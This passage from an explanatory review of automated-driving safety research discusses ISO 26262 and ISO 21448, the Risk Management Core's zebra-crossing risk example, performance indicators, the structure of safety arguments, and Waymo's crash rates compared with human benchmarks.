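Nolte and Maurer look for gaps in the standards behind this process. They compare ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers risks that arise without a failure, with ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the general standard for systems engineering. The general standard starts from the needs of the people a system affects. ISO 26262 considers these needs mainly where laws and standards express them, and ISO 21448 does not mention them explicitly. Yet ISO 21448 requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk, and Nolte and Maurer argue that developers cannot do this without asking the people who will bear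 the risk. The omission did little harm while the customer was the main party concerned and a driver stayed in control, but a driverless car also affects people who are not customers, such as pedestrians.

Their remedy is to adapt SysML, a graphical language for describing systems, to the vocabulary of automated driving. In their example, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and the model links that pedestrian to the general public as an affected group. Such models help keep documents consistent but cannot be used to detect a missing scenario, and the authors admit drawing the diagrams is tedious. They also report that industry resists the method because it is hard to learn and adds work. Winner described much the same resistance in 2013.

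### Risk without a failure

ISO 21448, published in 2022 under the title "Safety of the intended functionality", covers mistakes a car makes when nothing in it has failed, which Winner had found missing from ISO 26262. It distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. The specification may leave out something the car needs to do, or the car's performance may fall short of what a situation requires.

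In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2023), Graubohm, Loba and colleagues explain the chain of events that the standard describes. For example, low sun blinds a camera (the triggering condition), so the car fails to brake (hazardous behaviour) and comes too close to where a pedestrian could be (the hazard). If a pedestrian is there, the result is a hazardous event, which may lead to harm. The standard often uses "hazardous behaviour" without defining it, so they define it as a concrete action of the vehicle that can be seen from outside.

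They then test a method that the standard suggests for finding triggering conditions. Engineers draw a diagram of the vehicle's controllers, sensors and actuators. For each command that passes between them, they ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or too long or too short. The authors derive 14 unsafe commands from two hazardous behaviours towards pedestrians and look for circumstances that could cause those commands. The method depends heavily on its starting list of hazardous behaviours, because any that the engineers forget are missing from every later step. The authors also criticise the standard's own example for stopping at general causes, which tends to reveal only known weaknesses.

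Salem and colleagues address how much risk is acceptable and how much of it each safety measure removes, neither of which ISO 26262 states. Leaving these judgements implicit worked for assistance systems because the human driver served as the standard of comparison. The Risk Management Core replaces the implicit judgement with a loop in which engineers estimate the risk, compare it with a stated limit, add measures and estimate again. They record separately how much a measure should reduce the risk and how reliably it has to work.

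The worked example is a zebra crossing. Under the specification, the car must stop for a pedestrian who is near the crossing and wants to use it. A pedestrian who crosses the road a little way in front of the crossing does not meet that condition, so the car drives on as specified. The authors imagine 1,000 automated vans in Berlin that run 22 hours a day and together kill one person a year in this way, or one per 8 million operating hours. For human drivers, they use the one pedestrian death recorded at Berlin's crossings in six years to calculate a rate of one per 2.2 billion hours. (The printed mileage for Berlin is too low by a factor of 1,000, but the result fits the correct figure.) The vans would be about 270 times as dangerous as human drivers, so the specification has to change.

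The example compares invented numbers with a single death in six years, which is compatible with a true rate several times higher or many times lower. Nobody could check such a limit by counting deaths. If the vans were exactly as safe as the human drivers, they would cause one such death in about 270 years, and the accident-free test of three reference distances would take 800 years. A limit for one scenario needs evidence from simulation, near misses or the vehicle's own measurements.

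### What a car can measure about itself

Maurer's group has long studied how a car can measure its own performance. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) ask which values each part of the car should report about its own performance, and who decides. They cite Maurer's 2000 thesis, the 2017 design loop and Reschka's work on skill and ability graphs, which show what skills a driving task needs and how well the car can currently perform them. These citations document a link to the group's earlier research, though again through theses and conference papers.

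Safety engineers start from hazards and might want to know how often the car misses a pedestrian, but the car cannot count pedestrians it fails to detect. The experts who built the perception function therefore propose substitutes, such as the neural network's uncertainty, the time of day, the weather and the car's speed. They also work upwards from known faults and add, for example, a warning that dirt covers the lens or that the processor is overheating. A coordinator merges both lists, with a unit and a range for each value, and system architects check whether the hardware can supply them.

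The authors tried the process in a project with about 40 institutions. They found that it clarified who had to supply what, but their evidence was their own impressions, and they did not achieve fully traceable documentation. They left the thresholds for later work and found no simple way to include the choice of response, so engineers can use the process to determine that lens dirt should be measured, but not how much dirt should make the car slow down.

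### Why test results do not make a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured set of claims and evidence that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, explain why passed tests alone are not enough. Nobody can fully describe public traffic in advance, so the requirements have gaps, and tests derived from them have the same gaps. Someone has to explain why the evidence nevertheless supports release and whether its assumptions still hold once the car is on the road.

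Their structure contains several arguments. Suppose, for illustration, that Schuldt's constriction assist had passed all 36 tests. Each argument would still have work to do:

| Argument | What it has to show | What the 36 passes leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable where it operates | Is the risk also low in the 2,124 combinations nobody tested? |
| Process | The organisation can develop a safe vehicle and follows its own procedures | Did the team test the version it is about to sell? |
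| Conformity and compliance | The process meets the relevant standards and the law | Which standards apply, and why those? |
| Context | Outsiders can understand the system, its terms and its area of use | On which roads and at what speeds may it operate? |
| Soundness | The authors have dealt with doubts about the argument itself | Why would these tests have exposed a dangerous fault? |

Loba and colleagues' process argument covers both conformity with standards that a company chooses to follow and compliance with laws that it must obey. The soundness argument is the most useful addition, because it requires the authors to describe how they looked for weaknesses in their own case, for instance through independent reviews.

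The product argument compares the fleet's overall record with a limit and separately examines the risk in individual scenarios, known and unknown. How the limits for the fleet and for individual scenarios should relate to each other is still an open question. A company could meet a limit on total deaths while one type of crossing remained far too dangerous.

The structure builds mainly on a framework from VVM. The authors, who include engineers from the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD, developed the structure in a project on driverless trucks. They have not published the full argument behind it, and they do not show that assessors using it find more errors. They concede that the structure of any argument is partly subjective.

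Regulation now makes safety arguments hard to avoid. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer of an automated driving system to define its own criteria for acceptable risk, and Loba and colleagues interpret it as calling for a safety argument. UL 4600, an American standard whose current text they date to 2023, gives criteria for judging a safety case but no procedure for constructing one. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for the safety of automated driving systems, replaced an earlier ISO report in 2025. Manufacturers still have to justify their choice among overlapping standards, and there are few court rulings on how the legal texts apply.

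### Driverless fleets and the 2018 prediction

Winner and colleagues predicted that statistical proof of safety would come only after release. Waymo, an American company that carries passengers in driverless cars, has since provided a test of that prediction. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers driving up to January 2025. The researchers found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had.

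The human benchmark was roughly one such crash in four to five million miles, so the fleet had driven about 12 or 13 reference distances for this severity. Human drivers would have had about a dozen of these crashes over that distance, and an 85% reduction leaves two. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have less than a one in a thousand chance of having so few. This is a clear pass by the reasoning of 2018, and it came years after the first passengers rode without a driver.

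The prediction has held for serious injuries, but by September 2025 Waymo had not driven far enough to provide the proof for deaths. It had reported 127 million driverless miles, or about 200 million kilometres, which is 2% of the ten billion kilometres that the 2018 chapter calculated for the Autobahn. At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's distance is about 1.4 times the average distance between deaths, and even a test with no deaths needs three times that average.

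The result depends on the human benchmark, which can be misleading. People do not report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones, and too high an estimate makes human drivers look worse than they are. This matters less for serious injuries, which rarely go unreported. City streets also differ from the average road, so Kusano and colleagues matched the benchmark to the places, road types and vehicle types of the Waymo fleet. Waymo employs the authors and has an obvious interest in the outcome. However, the crash data come from reports that the company must file with the American road safety regulator, so outsiders can repeat most of the calculation, although they must rely on Waymo for the mileage.

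The average driver is also a debatable comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for estimating lives saved, because those people are part of the traffic that the cars replace. A passenger who would otherwise have driven sober and attentively gains less than 85%.

A good average is not enough to support the product argument either. Nolte and Maurer hold that a claim that a system is several times better than a human driver always needs support from individual scenarios. Kusano and colleagues partly provide this by analysing 11 types of crash separately. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, and no type became significantly more common. The rarest types, though, had so few crashes in 56.7 million miles that a moderate increase could easily go unnoticed.
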